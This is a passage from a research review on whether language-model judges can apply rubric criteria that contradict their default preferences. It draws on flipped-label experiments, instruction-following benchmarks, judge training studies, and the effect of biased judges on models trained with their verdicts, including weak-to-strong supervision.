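Jia and colleagues found that rule-following improved greatly with model size, while the scale-reversal test slightly favored the smaller Qwen model. Both can be true, largely because their gains came from judges guessing less, which the scale-reversal test corrects for. A judge that becomes more consistent has a higher A_floor as well as a higher A_flip, and the deficit falls only if A_flip rises more than A_floor. This correction is right for measuring a number habit, but it removes most of the improvement that an accuracy test would record.

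The two experiments also tested model sizes that hardly overlap. In Jia and colleagues' results, most of the improvement came between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The scale-reversal experiment compared two Qwen models well above this range, where a difference of 0.02 in either direction would not be surprising.

There is no obvious reason why larger models would be better at ignoring what numbers usually mean. A very small judge may be unable to recognise which answer is more concise, but any judge in the experiment could presumably remember that 1 now means excellent if asked directly. If judges treat high scores as good because they have seen many scales with the best score at the top, a larger model may have learned this as thoroughly as a smaller one.

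## Evidence from flipped labels and other unusual instructions

When a judge fails under a reversed rubric, we often can't tell whether it could see the relevant difference, and sometimes we don't know what the right verdict was. Simple classification tasks remove most of this doubt. For example, almost any language model can tell that a review calling a film "lovely and poignant" is positive. If a researcher tells a model to label positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive", the correct answer is known, and the model's accuracy with ordinary labels shows how well it reads reviews. A model that scores 95% with ordinary labels and 10% with swapped ones understands the reviews but has trouble applying the rule.

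Most of the models in these experiments label text or answer questions rather than judge other models' answers, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about judges. But they cover a wide range of model sizes, from 80 million to 540 billion parameters.

### Flipped examples in the prompt

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) put 16 examples of each class in the prompt and reversed the labels on some or all of them. They never told the models to swap the labels, so the models had to work out the rule from the examples. They tested 100 items from each of six two-label datasets, including film reviews, financial news and hate speech. The test items kept their original labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would score close to 0%, while one that ignored them would keep its ordinary accuracy.

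Measured against the original labels, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with ordinary examples and 22.5% when every example was flipped. If it always answered with one of the two labels, its opposed accuracy was 77.5%, which gives an r (rule-following) of 0.68 and a d (default pull) of 0.13. Smaller models hardly changed their answers. Google's PaLM offers the fairest comparison of sizes, because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data and procedure. Its larger versions also followed the flipped examples better, and the lowest score of any PaLM model was 31%.

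Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale, but one of their results fits this poorly. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, yet its accuracy fell only to chance even when every example label was flipped. They classed it as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which makes the claim about size partly circular. On two of the datasets, this model was also no better than chance with ordinary labels, so it failed to flip them because it could not tell the classes apart.

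A second experiment replaced the labels with "Foo" and "Bar", which have no relevant meaning to override. With these labels, a mid-sized OpenAI model called text-curie-001 scored 94% on film reviews, 74 points higher than its accuracy at following flipped labels on the same dataset. It could evidently read the reviews and learn an arbitrary rule from examples, so the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative" must have caused its failure with flipped labels. The smallest models often did no better than guessing even with Foo and Bar, so they may have failed to flip because they never learned the rule from the examples. A judge whose rule is stated in plain words doesn't need to learn it from examples.

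Familiar wording also affected small models more than large ones. When the prompt said "Review" and "Sentiment" instead of "Input" and "Output", the smallest model in OpenAI's Codex family got worse at using the labels Foo and Bar on all three datasets tested, while the largest was almost unaffected. Wei and colleagues suggest that such words encourage a small model to rely on what it already knows. Words like "quality" and "helpful" in a judge's prompt might have the same effect.

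Models of every size flipped their answers on one dataset, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective. The researchers could not explain this result. Perhaps the models associated these sentences only weakly with the two labels, so there was little to override.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Wei and colleagues also tested Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. This training helped the models learn arbitrary labels. With Foo and Bar as labels, the 8-billion-parameter version gained 9.6 points and almost caught up with the untuned 62-billion-parameter model. But when every example was flipped, each Flan-PaLM model followed the examples less well than its untuned counterpart on every dataset. No Flan-PaLM model's accuracy against the original labels fell below chance.

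This seems to contradict the experiment by Pitis and colleagues, in which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave bad answers high marks only after instruction tuning. The results probably differ because Pitis and colleagues stated their rule in words, and instruction tuning teaches models to follow stated rules. Flipped examples contain no instruction, and instruction tuning can strengthen the ordinary meanings of labels because it uses labels with those meanings. A developer who wants a judge to apply an unusual standard should therefore state it rather than rely on a few graded examples to convey it.

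Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to restore the lost ability. They trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets, after removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary words, numbers and strings of letters. The model therefore had to work out from the examples what each label stood for. The training contained no flipped labels.

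The flipped-label test of symbol tuning reverses the labels of both the examples and the test items, so a higher score means the model followed the flipped labels more often. Symbol tuning raised accuracy by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion one and 34.0 for the 540-billion one. But all three had started far below chance, and on average they ended close to it, although they did much better than chance on three of the six datasets.

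An average near 50% doesn't mean that these models were guessing. The largest model also became slightly more accurate with ordinary labels, so its r rose by about 0.35. The smallest lost 6 to 7 points with ordinary labels, so its r rose by only about 0.20, and it also guessed more, with g up by about 0.14. These estimates are rough because the ordinary accuracies come from eleven tasks and the flipped ones from six.

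A thousand training steps took only 16 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model, and most of the benefit on ordinary and arbitrary labels came within one or two thousand steps. Training also corrected the 8-billion-parameter model's failure to follow flipped labels, so that failure was not an inevitable result of its size, though the model lost some of its accuracy elsewhere.

### Stating the swap in words

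Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, gave the models no examples and stated the rule directly, as in a rubric. They used nine two-class datasets and three kinds of label. For film reviews, the natural labels were "positive" and "negative", "1" and "0", or "yes" and "no". The neutral labels were pairs of words unrelated to sentiment, such as "lake" and "river". The unnatural labels swapped the natural pairs, so the models had to label a positive review "negative", "0" or "no".

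Larger models generally did better with natural and neutral labels. With unnatural labels, the trend depended on the model family. Accuracy rose with size for Vicuna (7 and 13 billion parameters) and for OpenAI's models, but fell for OPT-IML (1.3 and 30 billion). For Flan-T5, which ranged from 80 million to 11 billion, it fell and then rose. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML did worse than chance with these labels, so they were mostly ignoring the instruction. The trends for Vicuna and OPT-IML are based on only two models each.

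The hardest condition swapped the actual names of the classes, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 averaged only about 50% on it, but the results varied widely between tasks. On one set of film reviews, GPT-4 lost 5 points compared with ordinary labels and ChatGPT gained 1. On SICK, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, GPT-4 lost 99 points and ChatGPT lost 96. If GPT-4 had been guessing, it would have lost about half its accuracy, so a loss of 99 points means that it classified almost every pair correctly but gave the ordinary label anyway. The instruction had the same form in both tasks, yet GPT-4's default pull was about 0.05 on the film reviews and 0.99 on the sentence pairs.

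Li and colleagues suspect that sentence-pair tasks require more reasoning, which makes the label swap harder. In support of this, GPT-4 and ChatGPT both did much better on these tasks when asked to think step by step. Their overall averages rose well above chance, though ChatGPT's accuracy fell on all three sentiment datasets. Even then, GPT-4 remained 24.3 points below its accuracy with ordinary labels, and ChatGPT 16.8 points below. The largest Flan-T5, Vicuna and OPT-IML models stayed below chance.

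GPT-4's results suggest that a model's ability to follow a rule depends on the rule. A judge that reliably prefers short replies when told to could still ignore a rule about which arguments count as valid.

Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, used the same datasets and labels to test how training a language model to handle images affects it. They started from Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and scores fell after nearly every kind of fine-tuning, including training on a widely used set of questions about images. Scores fell less when the training data included explicit instructions about the output format.

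The decline is hard to interpret because the scoring measures word overlap with the expected answer. For example, "the movie review is positive" earns only 0.4 when the expected answer is "positive", so some of the decline may come from wordier answers with the right label. The experiment also doesn't compare models of different sizes. But it does show that fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can make a small model worse at following output instructions, which matters to anyone who adapts such a model into a judge.

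### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Results also got worse with size in model families other than OPT-IML. In 2022, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In Memo Trap, one of the winning tasks, models had to end a well-known saying with a different word. Larger models were more likely to give the usual ending, presumably because they had memorised the saying more thoroughly.

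*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022) tested the contest's tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. On several tasks, accuracy fell as the models got larger but recovered in the largest one. One explanation is that mid-sized models have learned the familiar answer well enough to be misled by it, and only very large models can also recognise that the prompt requires a different one.

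A larger judge could likewise have both a stronger default and a better ability to set it aside, and which grows faster may depend on the range of sizes. If so, comparing judges with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters would not reliably predict how one with 300 billion behaves.

### Instructions that contradict training habits

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on instructions that ask for the opposite of what human annotators usually reward when preparing training data. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Some ask for a set number of spelling mistakes, code without comments, or ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks. In one task, the model gets ten easy questions and has to answer exactly five correctly.

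The results for two sizes of Qwen3 let us compare the effects of model size and reasoning. The "Thinking" versions, unlike the "Instruct" versions, reason at length before answering. All figures are percentages.

| Qwen3 version | Overall, English | Overall, Chinese | Deliberately wrong answers, English | Deliberately wrong answers, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B Instruct | 30.4 | 31.4 | 14.3 | 6.5 |
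| 235B Instruct | 40.3 | 43.3 | 21.9 | 20.4 |
| 30B Thinking | 49.2 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 93.2 |
| 235B Thinking | 54.2 | 70.6 | 58.4 | 94.6 |

The larger model scored 5 to 12 points higher overall, and reasoning added 14 to 30 points. The smaller model with reasoning clearly beat the larger one without it. But the Thinking and Instruct versions are separate releases with different post-training, so the gain may not come entirely from reasoning before the answer. The comparison also includes no truly small model, although the 30-billion-parameter one uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

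Reasoning made Qwen3 much worse at one type of question, in which the model should point out that the task is faulty. An example is a sum with four answer options, none of them correct. In English, the larger model scored 34.8% on these questions without reasoning and 5.9% with it. But this type differs from the rest of the benchmark. Nothing in the prompt tells the model to look for faults, so a model that picks the nearest option is arguably doing what it was asked to do.

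Other model families show how much performance depends on the developer's training. On English tasks that require deliberately wrong answers, OpenAI's models ranged from 31% for GPT-4.1 to 94% for o3-mini, which beat the full o3 model's 79%. Skill with ordinary instructions is also a poor guide to skill with unusual ones. The Instruct version of the larger Qwen3 ranked fifth on IFEval, which tests conventional instructions, but fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*.

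### Recognising when to act and being willing to

None of these tests separates how well a model recognises the relevant case from how readily it responds to it. Dong and colleagues measured the two separately for tool use, and their results by model size are informative even though their prompts contained no rule that opposed a preference. They scored each question from −3 to +3 by how much closer to normal a tool would bring a situation, and "yes" was correct for any score above zero. They then estimated the score at which each model would say "yes" half the time. That score would be zero for an unbiased model and positive for one biased towards "no".

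In the Qwen3 family, the crossing point was above 3 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 2.78 for 8 billion, 2.36 for 14 billion and 0.14 for 32 billion. It also moved closer to zero as models got larger in the Gemma family and in most of the Qwen3.5 family. Part of this shift comes from greater sensitivity, because the crossing point is roughly the model's bias divided by its sensitivity. A model that gets better at recognising when a tool would help will have a crossing point closer to zero even if it is just as reluctant as before.

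For Qwen3, this explains less than half of the change. Sensitivity rose from 0.34 to 0.58 between the smallest and largest of these models, which by itself would lower a crossing point of 3 only to about 1.8. But most of the fall comes from the step between 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the trend depends heavily on one model. Across all families, bias was not related to size, because some families are more reluctant than others.

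A model's bias on these questions also did not predict its bias on other tests. The correlation was close to zero on three of four benchmarks about when to act, and on the fourth it was positive only because of three models. Sensitivity was more consistent, agreeing with three of the four benchmarks. If reluctance to use a tool doesn't carry over between benchmarks, it is unlikely to predict how a model will judge essays.

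Even so, the results resemble those from judges given opposite criteria, where discrimination also improved with size more clearly than default pull declined.

### How far this carries over to rubrics

Success with swapped labels doesn't show that a model can apply a rubric that goes against its preferences. Swapping labels is unusually simple, because the model can classify the text as it always does and then write the other label. A judge that normally prefers long replies can't apply an accuracy rubric by reversing its usual verdict, because it would then choose the short reply whether or not that reply is accurate. It has to compare the replies again, this time on accuracy.

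A model's failure to follow flipped labels is also weak evidence that it can't apply a rubric against its preferences. In a label experiment, the model has to override the usual meaning of a word, which is nearly the same for every item, whereas a judge's preference for length may be strong on one pair and negligible on the next. GPT-4 almost never called an entailment a "contradiction" when told to, but we can't infer from this whether it would mark down a long reply. Both of Uyar's judges almost always followed a false answer key, so even small models will go against the usual answer when the prompt makes the step simple enough.

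When a rubric has several criteria, a judge can follow its default on one of them and still reach the right verdict. If each of five criteria is worth one point and the judge gets one wrong this way, an answer that should win five to none still wins four to one, but an answer that should win three to two can lose. A default that affects only a few criteria may therefore do no harm on easy pairs but decide close ones. With swapped labels, the judge makes only one choice, so every lapse is an error.

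*Inverse IFEval* provides the closest evidence about judges. Its judges have to accept deliberate spelling mistakes and wrong answers, which a judge would normally mark down, whenever the instruction called for them. The first version of the judging setup agreed with human experts on 88% of answers. Agreement rose to 98% after the researchers chose the most accurate judge model for each type of instruction, adjusted the prompts, and added fuller explanations of the scoring and a few marked examples. They don't report how much each change contributed or name the judge models, so the improvement could come from better judges or from clearer rules.

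## What happens when small judges are trained to follow criteria

Training, like better prompting, can help a judge that misapplies an unusual rule. It can also help show why the judge failed, because fine-tuning changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number. If a modest amount of fine-tuning lets a small judge apply criteria it used to get wrong, its size did not cause the failures. If fine-tuning barely helps, size becomes a more plausible cause, although the training may just have been poorly suited to the model.

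### Opposite labels for the same pair

Jia and colleagues ran this experiment on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on roughly nine-tenths of their data and tested on topics and criteria not seen in training. Each training pair appeared twice, once with criteria that made answer A correct and once with criteria that made answer B correct. The model read the criteria, the request and both answers together and gave each answer a probability. Training aimed to reduce the loss, which was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

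This design makes a default preference useless. Suppose a judge ignores the criteria and gives answer A the same probability p both times. Its total loss on the pair is

−log p − log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = ½. Any preference between the answers makes the loss worse, and the judge can get below this minimum only by letting the criteria change its verdict. In ordinary preference data, each pair has a single label, so a judge can reduce its loss by learning what most users like.

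The table gives aligned and opposed accuracy (A+ / A−) in percent, before and after training.

| Size | Unseen topics, untrained | Unseen topics, trained | Unseen criteria, untrained | Unseen criteria, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 88.1 / 82.6 | 97.9 / 97.2 | 89.3 / 78.3 | 97.2 / 96.3 |
| 4B | 86.2 / 78.6 | 97.0 / 97.5 | 86.6 / 73.5 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
| 1.7B | 73.7 / 64.3 | 92.9 / 92.9 | 78.9 / 60.9 | 93.3 / 92.3 |
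| 0.6B | 64.3 / 54.7 | 68.4 / 63.8 | 57.3 / 49.3 | 56.6 / 53.5 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter judge improved most. Its opposed accuracy rose by about 29 points on the topics and 31 on the criteria, which put it ahead of an untrained GPT-4.1 on both. Training took at most three passes through the data on a single graphics processor. So the three larger models' poor performance on opposed criteria was not an inevitable result of their size.

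The gap between the two accuracies almost disappeared for these three judges. That is weak evidence by itself, because the user's choice is a poor stand-in for a judge's own default. But r (rule-following) and d (default pull) can't add up to more than 1. On the unseen topics, the trained 4B judge has an r of 0.945, so its default can determine at most 5.5% of its verdicts, compared with an estimated third or more before training. For the 1.7B judge, that maximum fell from 62% to 14%. Position bias can't explain the improvement either. Each pair is shown in the same order under both sets of criteria, but the correct answer differs, so a judge that always picks the first answer is right under only one set.

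As a control, Jia and colleagues also trained the 4B model without showing it any criteria. It then matched the users' choices in 64.6% of the topic pairs, up from 59.5%, and in 62.3% of the criteria pairs, down from 65.1%. The large gains therefore depended on the criteria rather than on better guesses about what users like.

### Noise in the criteria

Jia and colleagues also added the noise from their tests (deleted, irrelevant and replaced criteria) to the training data. Without it, the 4B judge did about as well on intact criteria but worse on opposed sets with replacements. Its accuracy on those sets fell from 93.5% to 89.5% on the topics and from 90.5% to 87.8% on the criteria.

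Most of the improvement on replaced criteria came from the basic training, since the untrained 4B judge scored only 67.9% and 57.8%. Some of the improvement may have come only from the judge learning to count every criterion equally, as the labels do.

### Scoring each answer alone

The 4B model did much worse when it had to score each answer without seeing the other. This version used the standard reward-model loss, −log σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ is the score of the answer that should win, s₂ is the score of the other answer and σ converts the difference into a probability. Accuracy was 78.4% on aligned and 76.0% on opposed topic items, compared with 97.0% and 97.5% for the judge that read both answers together. The untrained model, which also saw both answers, reached 86.2% and 78.6%.

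Jia and colleagues think that many criteria only make sense as comparisons. It is easy to tell which of two replies about boiling water is more detailed, but harder to decide how many points a 100-word reply deserves for detail. The experiment changed both the loss and the input, so it doesn't prove that the missing comparison caused the whole drop.

When a judge reads answers together, their order can affect its judgment. Wang and colleagues found a strong position bias in RewardAnything, the 8-billion-parameter judge that Yu and colleagues had trained to follow principles. On JudgeBench, it was right in 77.1% of cases when the better answer came first and in 65.1% when it came second.

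### The floor between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters

Training did little for the smallest model. Its r rose from 0.19 to 0.32 on the unseen topics and from 0.07 to 0.10 on the unseen criteria, and the second change is small enough to be chance. Most of its verdicts still look like guesses. A model this small seems to struggle mainly with working out which answer the criteria favour. If it could do that and were held back only by a strong default preference, it should have improved as the larger models did.

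This floor may not be a general minimum size for judges. Jia and colleagues tested only one model family, with no size between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and report a single learning rate for all models. The smallest model might have needed different settings or more data. The task is also demanding, because the model has to apply four or five criteria while comparing two complete answers, sometimes from conversations with several turns. A model with 0.6 billion parameters might still learn to apply a simpler criterion, such as "prefer the shorter answer", whatever its default preference.

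### Learning to see the difference or to follow the rule

The results don't show what the larger models learned from training. These judges may have learned to put the criteria before their own preferences, or they may have become better at recognising depth, playfulness or a clear structure. Either would raise their accuracy on opposed items.

The 1.7B judge gained 19 points on the aligned items. Greater obedience could have raised accuracy on both sets, because many of the "aligned" criteria probably contradict the judge's real default. If they matched it, the gain would favour the second explanation, since a judge that only became more obedient should gain little where the rule and its default already agree.

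The missing test is to ask the judge property questions such as "Which answer is more concise?" on the same pairs before and after training. If the untrained 1.7B judge already answered these questions correctly about 93% of the time, its earlier errors under the rubric came from failing to apply the rubric to differences it could already detect. If its accuracy on these questions rose from 70% to 93% along with its accuracy under the rubric, training mostly taught it to detect those differences.

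A stricter version would train a second copy of the model only on these property questions, not on which answer is better. If that copy then did as well under opposed criteria as the one trained on verdicts, the main problem was that the model had trouble telling which answer had the property. If it correctly identified the concise answer but still chose the long one, the problem was that it didn't follow the criterion.

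The judges may also have learned patterns in how GPT-4o writes criteria. If a judge could infer from the wording which answer GPT-4o was arguing for, it wouldn't need to read the answers. Bagaria and colleagues could often predict their judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, and it would be useful to test whether that is possible here too.

One result makes it less likely that the 4B judge relied on such clues. Jia and colleagues wrote four criteria themselves and had the judge rank 12 models on 522 user requests. When the criterion favored in-depth analysis, DeepSeek-R1 came first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last. When it favored concise, readable answers, the two swapped places. The rank correlation between the two lists was −0.83, close to a complete reversal. But averages over hundreds of requests can reverse even if many single verdicts are wrong. The researchers also compared these lists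 with a conventional reward model's ranking, so the result doesn't show how much the training contributed.

Depth and brevity are also both qualities people normally value in an answer, so a harder test would be to give the trained judges Pitis and colleagues' instruction to rate bad answers highly. Symbol tuning gives some reason for optimism. It made models better at following flipped labels, even though it never trained them on any, but on average they only reached about chance.

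### Training on stated principles

Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything from Qwen3-8B with about 4,000 rankings under 150 principles, none of which appear in their test, RABench. During training, the judge wrote several evaluations of the same answers, and reinforcement learning made those that scored above the group's average more likely. Most of an evaluation's score depended on how well it matched a reference ranking, with larger penalties for reversing two answers of very different quality. The rest depended on correct formatting.

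Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on RABench from 71.3% to 81.9%, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5%. When Yu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model to imitate correct evaluations, accuracy fell to 62.3%, below the untrained model. They think imitation led it to memorise its training data. But reinforcement learning can't be essential, because Jia and colleagues got very good results with supervised learning. One difference is that Yu and colleagues had the answers written to follow a given principle, so their data, unlike Jia and colleagues', doesn't systematically pair identical answers with opposite verdicts.

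Much of RewardAnything's improvement may come from better discrimination between good and bad answers. Another benchmark, RM-Bench, separates this ability from one default, a preference for detailed and heavily formatted answers. The correct answer has more of this style in the "easy" setting, and the wrong answer has more of it in the "hard" setting. For a judge that prefers this style, accuracy in the easy setting corresponds to A+ and accuracy in the hard setting to A−.

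| Judge | Style favours the correct answer | Style favours the wrong answer | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, 8B | 82.9% | 56.6% | 26.3 |
| Trained on principles, 8B | 80.2% | 63.7% | 16.5 |
| Ordinary reward model, 70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 25.0 |
| Trained on principles, 70B | 85.5% | 80.5% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 76.4% | 74.4% | 2.0 |
| RewardAnything, 8B | 89.4% | 84.4% | 5.0 |

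The first four rows come from Wang and colleagues and the last two from Yu and colleagues. The two teams average over the benchmark's domains differently, so their results are only roughly comparable.

Yu and colleagues told their judges to put factual accuracy before style and length. The untrained Qwen3-8B already followed this instruction well, with a gap of only 2 points. Training raised both accuracies by 10 points or more and slightly widened the gap. The largest gains were in mathematics (from 77.1% to 90.3%) and code (from 57.0% to 75.2%), where a judge has to work out which answer is correct. RewardAnything therefore became much better at recognising correct answers, but there was little room for training to improve how well it followed the instruction.

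Wang and colleagues trained their models on the narrower question of whether a single answer satisfies a single principle, such as clarity. The score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". This task is close to the property questions described above, because it doesn't involve choosing a preferred answer. The labels came from written human feedback. A language model extracted the principles from that feedback, and the researchers kept only those on which all the annotators of an answer agreed.

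Here the larger model gained more. Models trained on principles had a smaller style gap than ordinary reward models trained on the same prompts and answers, by about 10 points at 8 billion parameters and 20 at 70 billion. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose by only 1.1 points for the smaller model and 5.1 for the larger. The ordinary models never received a principle, so the comparison combines the effects of training and of stating the rule. Still, these results suggest that the large gains of Jia and colleagues' small judges may not carry over to harder criteria such as factual accuracy, where a small model often can't tell which answer meets the rule.

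### Training judges to ignore superficial traits

Developers can also train a judge against known biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* uses GPT-4o to write wrong answers with attractive features, such as extra length, citations or a confident tone, and adds them to ordinary preference data as answers that should lose. Its main measure is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong once a misleading feature is present.

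For Qwen2.5-7B, this share fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the specially written answers lowered it only to 20.7%, so those answers account for more than half of the improvement. Most of the drop came from reinforcement learning, as it had for Yu and colleagues. Imitating GPT-4o's reasoning alone left the share at 26.4%. For a second kind of judge, which outputs only a score, the share fell from 33.3% with ordinary training to 12.2%.

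The trained judge also seems to have learned to treat length, confidence and good formatting as signs of a bad answer, rather than ignore them. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 71.8% of the original pairs and 61.4% of the misleading pairs, in which the wrong answer had one of these features. After training, it was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the misleading ones. A judge that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. The score-only judges show the same pattern.

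If so, the training partly replaced the judge's preference for elaborate answers with a preference against them. That would help when elaborate answers are more likely to be wrong, but the judge could then have trouble applying "prefer the fullest answer", a criterion that used to match its default. In Jia and colleagues' data, length counts in an answer's favour under some criteria and against it under others, so a judge can't succeed just by learning to favour long answers or short ones. That kind of data is better for training a judge to apply many different rubrics.

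The researchers also gave the same training to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy rose gradually with size, both with and without misleading features. Among judges that write out their verdicts, these features overturned a smaller share of correct verdicts in larger models. For judges that only output a score, this share was low at every size. Small models can therefore learn to resist particular superficial features even if they remain worse at judging overall. Raising the share of specially written pairs from a fifth to half of the data did not make Qwen2.5-7B more resistant, and its accuracy on a general preference benchmark fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

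### Reasoning before the verdict

An easier remedy is to have the judge reason in writing before it decides. When Yu and colleagues switched off RewardAnything's reasoning, its accuracy on RABench fell from 81.9% to 73.9%, only 2.6 points above the untrained model. But they had trained it to reason first, so the drop may partly reflect that it wasn't used to answering without reasoning, and an untrained small judge might gain less from reasoning.

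Whether reasoning helps also depends on the criterion. Wang and colleagues used the same set of principles to train a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons and a 70-billion-parameter judge that answers without reasoning. The reasoning judge did better on JudgeBench (81.4% against 76.3%), where the winning answer is the correct one. It did worse on PrincipleBench (83.8% against 91.6%), which also covers qualities such as clarity and repetition. Its accuracy on relevance was 79.7%, against 94.9% for the other judge. The two started from different base models, so reasoning may not be the cause. But the pattern fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion that reasoning judges put too much weight on correctness.

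Reasoning also makes judges slower. Wang and colleagues' reasoning judge takes more than ten seconds per task, while their non-reasoning judge takes less than a tenth of a second. This difference matters if a small judge was chosen to save time.

### Judging one criterion at a time

Splitting a rubric into single criteria and asking the judge about each one separately may also help. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that when a judge assesses many criteria in one pass, its verdict on one can depend on which others are in the list. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for factual support when it considered that criterion alone, but 2 out of 5 when it also assessed comprehension and readability.

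The researchers used the separate verdicts to train the judge. A slowly updated copy of the model considers one criterion at a time, and the model learns to reason about each criterion as the copy does, even when given the whole list. This training needs no human labels. On a benchmark of scientific questions, agreement between separate and joint verdicts rose from 77% to 91% for Qwen3-8B and from 72% to 88% for Qwen3-32B. Size alone didn't solve the problem, since the largest of the three Qwen3 models was the least consistent on this benchmark before training.

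Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. The researchers also measured how often each judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on criteria from HealthBench.

| Judge | One criterion at a time | All together | All together, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% | 72.6% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 81.9% |

Both 8-billion-parameter judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they saw all the criteria together, while the two larger judges did slightly better with one at a time. If agreement with GPT-4.1 is a good measure of accuracy, training Qwen3-8B to imitate the verdicts it gave one criterion at a time moved it towards the less accurate of its two methods. The test set has only about 50 conversations, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

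RAND (2026) found that splitting a rubric into separate criteria generally gave worse results but might be useful for small models. The HealthBench figures don't support that exception, since the two smallest judges were the ones that did worse when the rubric was split. A developer would have to try both methods on their own judge and rubric.

Splitting a rubric into separate criteria can help when its priorities are unusual. The judge decides only whether each criterion is met, and a program can then combine the verdicts using the developer's weights, so the judge can't give style more weight than accuracy. But splitting doesn't help when the judge's default preference overrides a single criterion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 didn't follow the instruction to prefer bad answers, even though that instruction was already a single criterion.

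## Weak judges as supervisors of stronger models

A model trained on a judge's verdicts usually has no access to the rubric or the judge's reasons, so it learns whatever the verdicts reward. The harm from a misapplied rule depends more on whether the judge's errors favor the same kind of response than on how many errors there are.

### Random errors and errors in one direction

Suppose each comparison pushes the model by +1 towards the answer the rubric favours when the judge is right, and by −1 when it is wrong. A judge with accuracy A then gives an average push of

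A − (1 − A) = 2A − 1

If the errors are random, the average push is in the right direction whenever A is above 50%, but it is weaker than with a perfect judge. Each push is the same size whichever judge gives it, so the noise stays about the same while the average shrinks. Noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs about 1/(2A − 1)² times as many labels as with a perfect judge.

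| Accuracy | Average push | Labels needed, relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
| 75% | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 60% | 0.20 | 25 times |
| 55% | 0.10 | 100 times |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 35% | −0.30 | more labels make it worse |

"Random" here means that the judge is equally likely to err on every pair and that one error doesn't predict the next. Default preferences break this condition. In terms of r (rule-following) and d (default pull), the average push is

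2A+ − 1 = r + d on aligned pairs

2A− − 1 = r − d on opposed pairs

The push on opposed pairs therefore reverses once the judge's default preference determines more verdicts than the rule does. Guessing weakens both pushes but can't reverse either.

The two invented judges from earlier both had an average accuracy of 65% and an r of 0.30. The judge that mostly guessed gives a push of 0.34 on aligned pairs and 0.26 on opposed pairs, so its labels would teach the rule, though training would take about 15 times as many opposed labels as with a perfect judge. The judge with the strong default gives a push of 0.90 on aligned pairs and −0.30 on opposed pairs, so extra labels would only strengthen the trained model's tendency to go against the rule on opposed pairs.

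A developer could easily miss this, because opposed pairs may be rare. If they make up a tenth of the data, the judge with the strong default is right on 89% of all pairs. Under the rule "prefer the shortest answer that is correct", this judge would reward the short reply when the long one contains an error, and the long reply when both are correct. A model trained on those verdicts would learn to follow the rule only where it agrees with the judge's default, and would end up writing long, correct replies. Reversing the judge's verdicts on the opposed pairs would require knowing which pairs are opposed, and anyone who knows that already knows the right verdicts.

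For ordinary criteria, the push is probably in the intended direction most of the time. All but the smallest of the judges that Jia and colleagues tested stayed well above 50% on criteria that opposed the users' choices. But when instructed to reward bad answers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 still agreed with the usual labels on 86.5% of comparisons. It followed the instruction on only 13.5%, which would have given a push of −0.73, so a model trained on its verdicts would have learned to write good answers. The 70-billion-parameter version would have given a push of about 0.38 in the intended direction, but would have required roughly seven times as many labels.

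### Weak-to-strong generalization and debate

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* whether a strong model could learn more from a weak supervisor than the supervisor itself knew. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, errors included. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

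(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score of the same large model trained on correct labels. A value of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's errors did not lower the student's score.

The stronger student models usually did better than their weaker supervisors. On standard language tasks, a version of the method that let the student rely on its own confident predictions brought GPT-4, supervised by a GPT-2-level model, to a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Results were much worse on the task closest to judging, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Simple fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap between the weak and strong models on that task.

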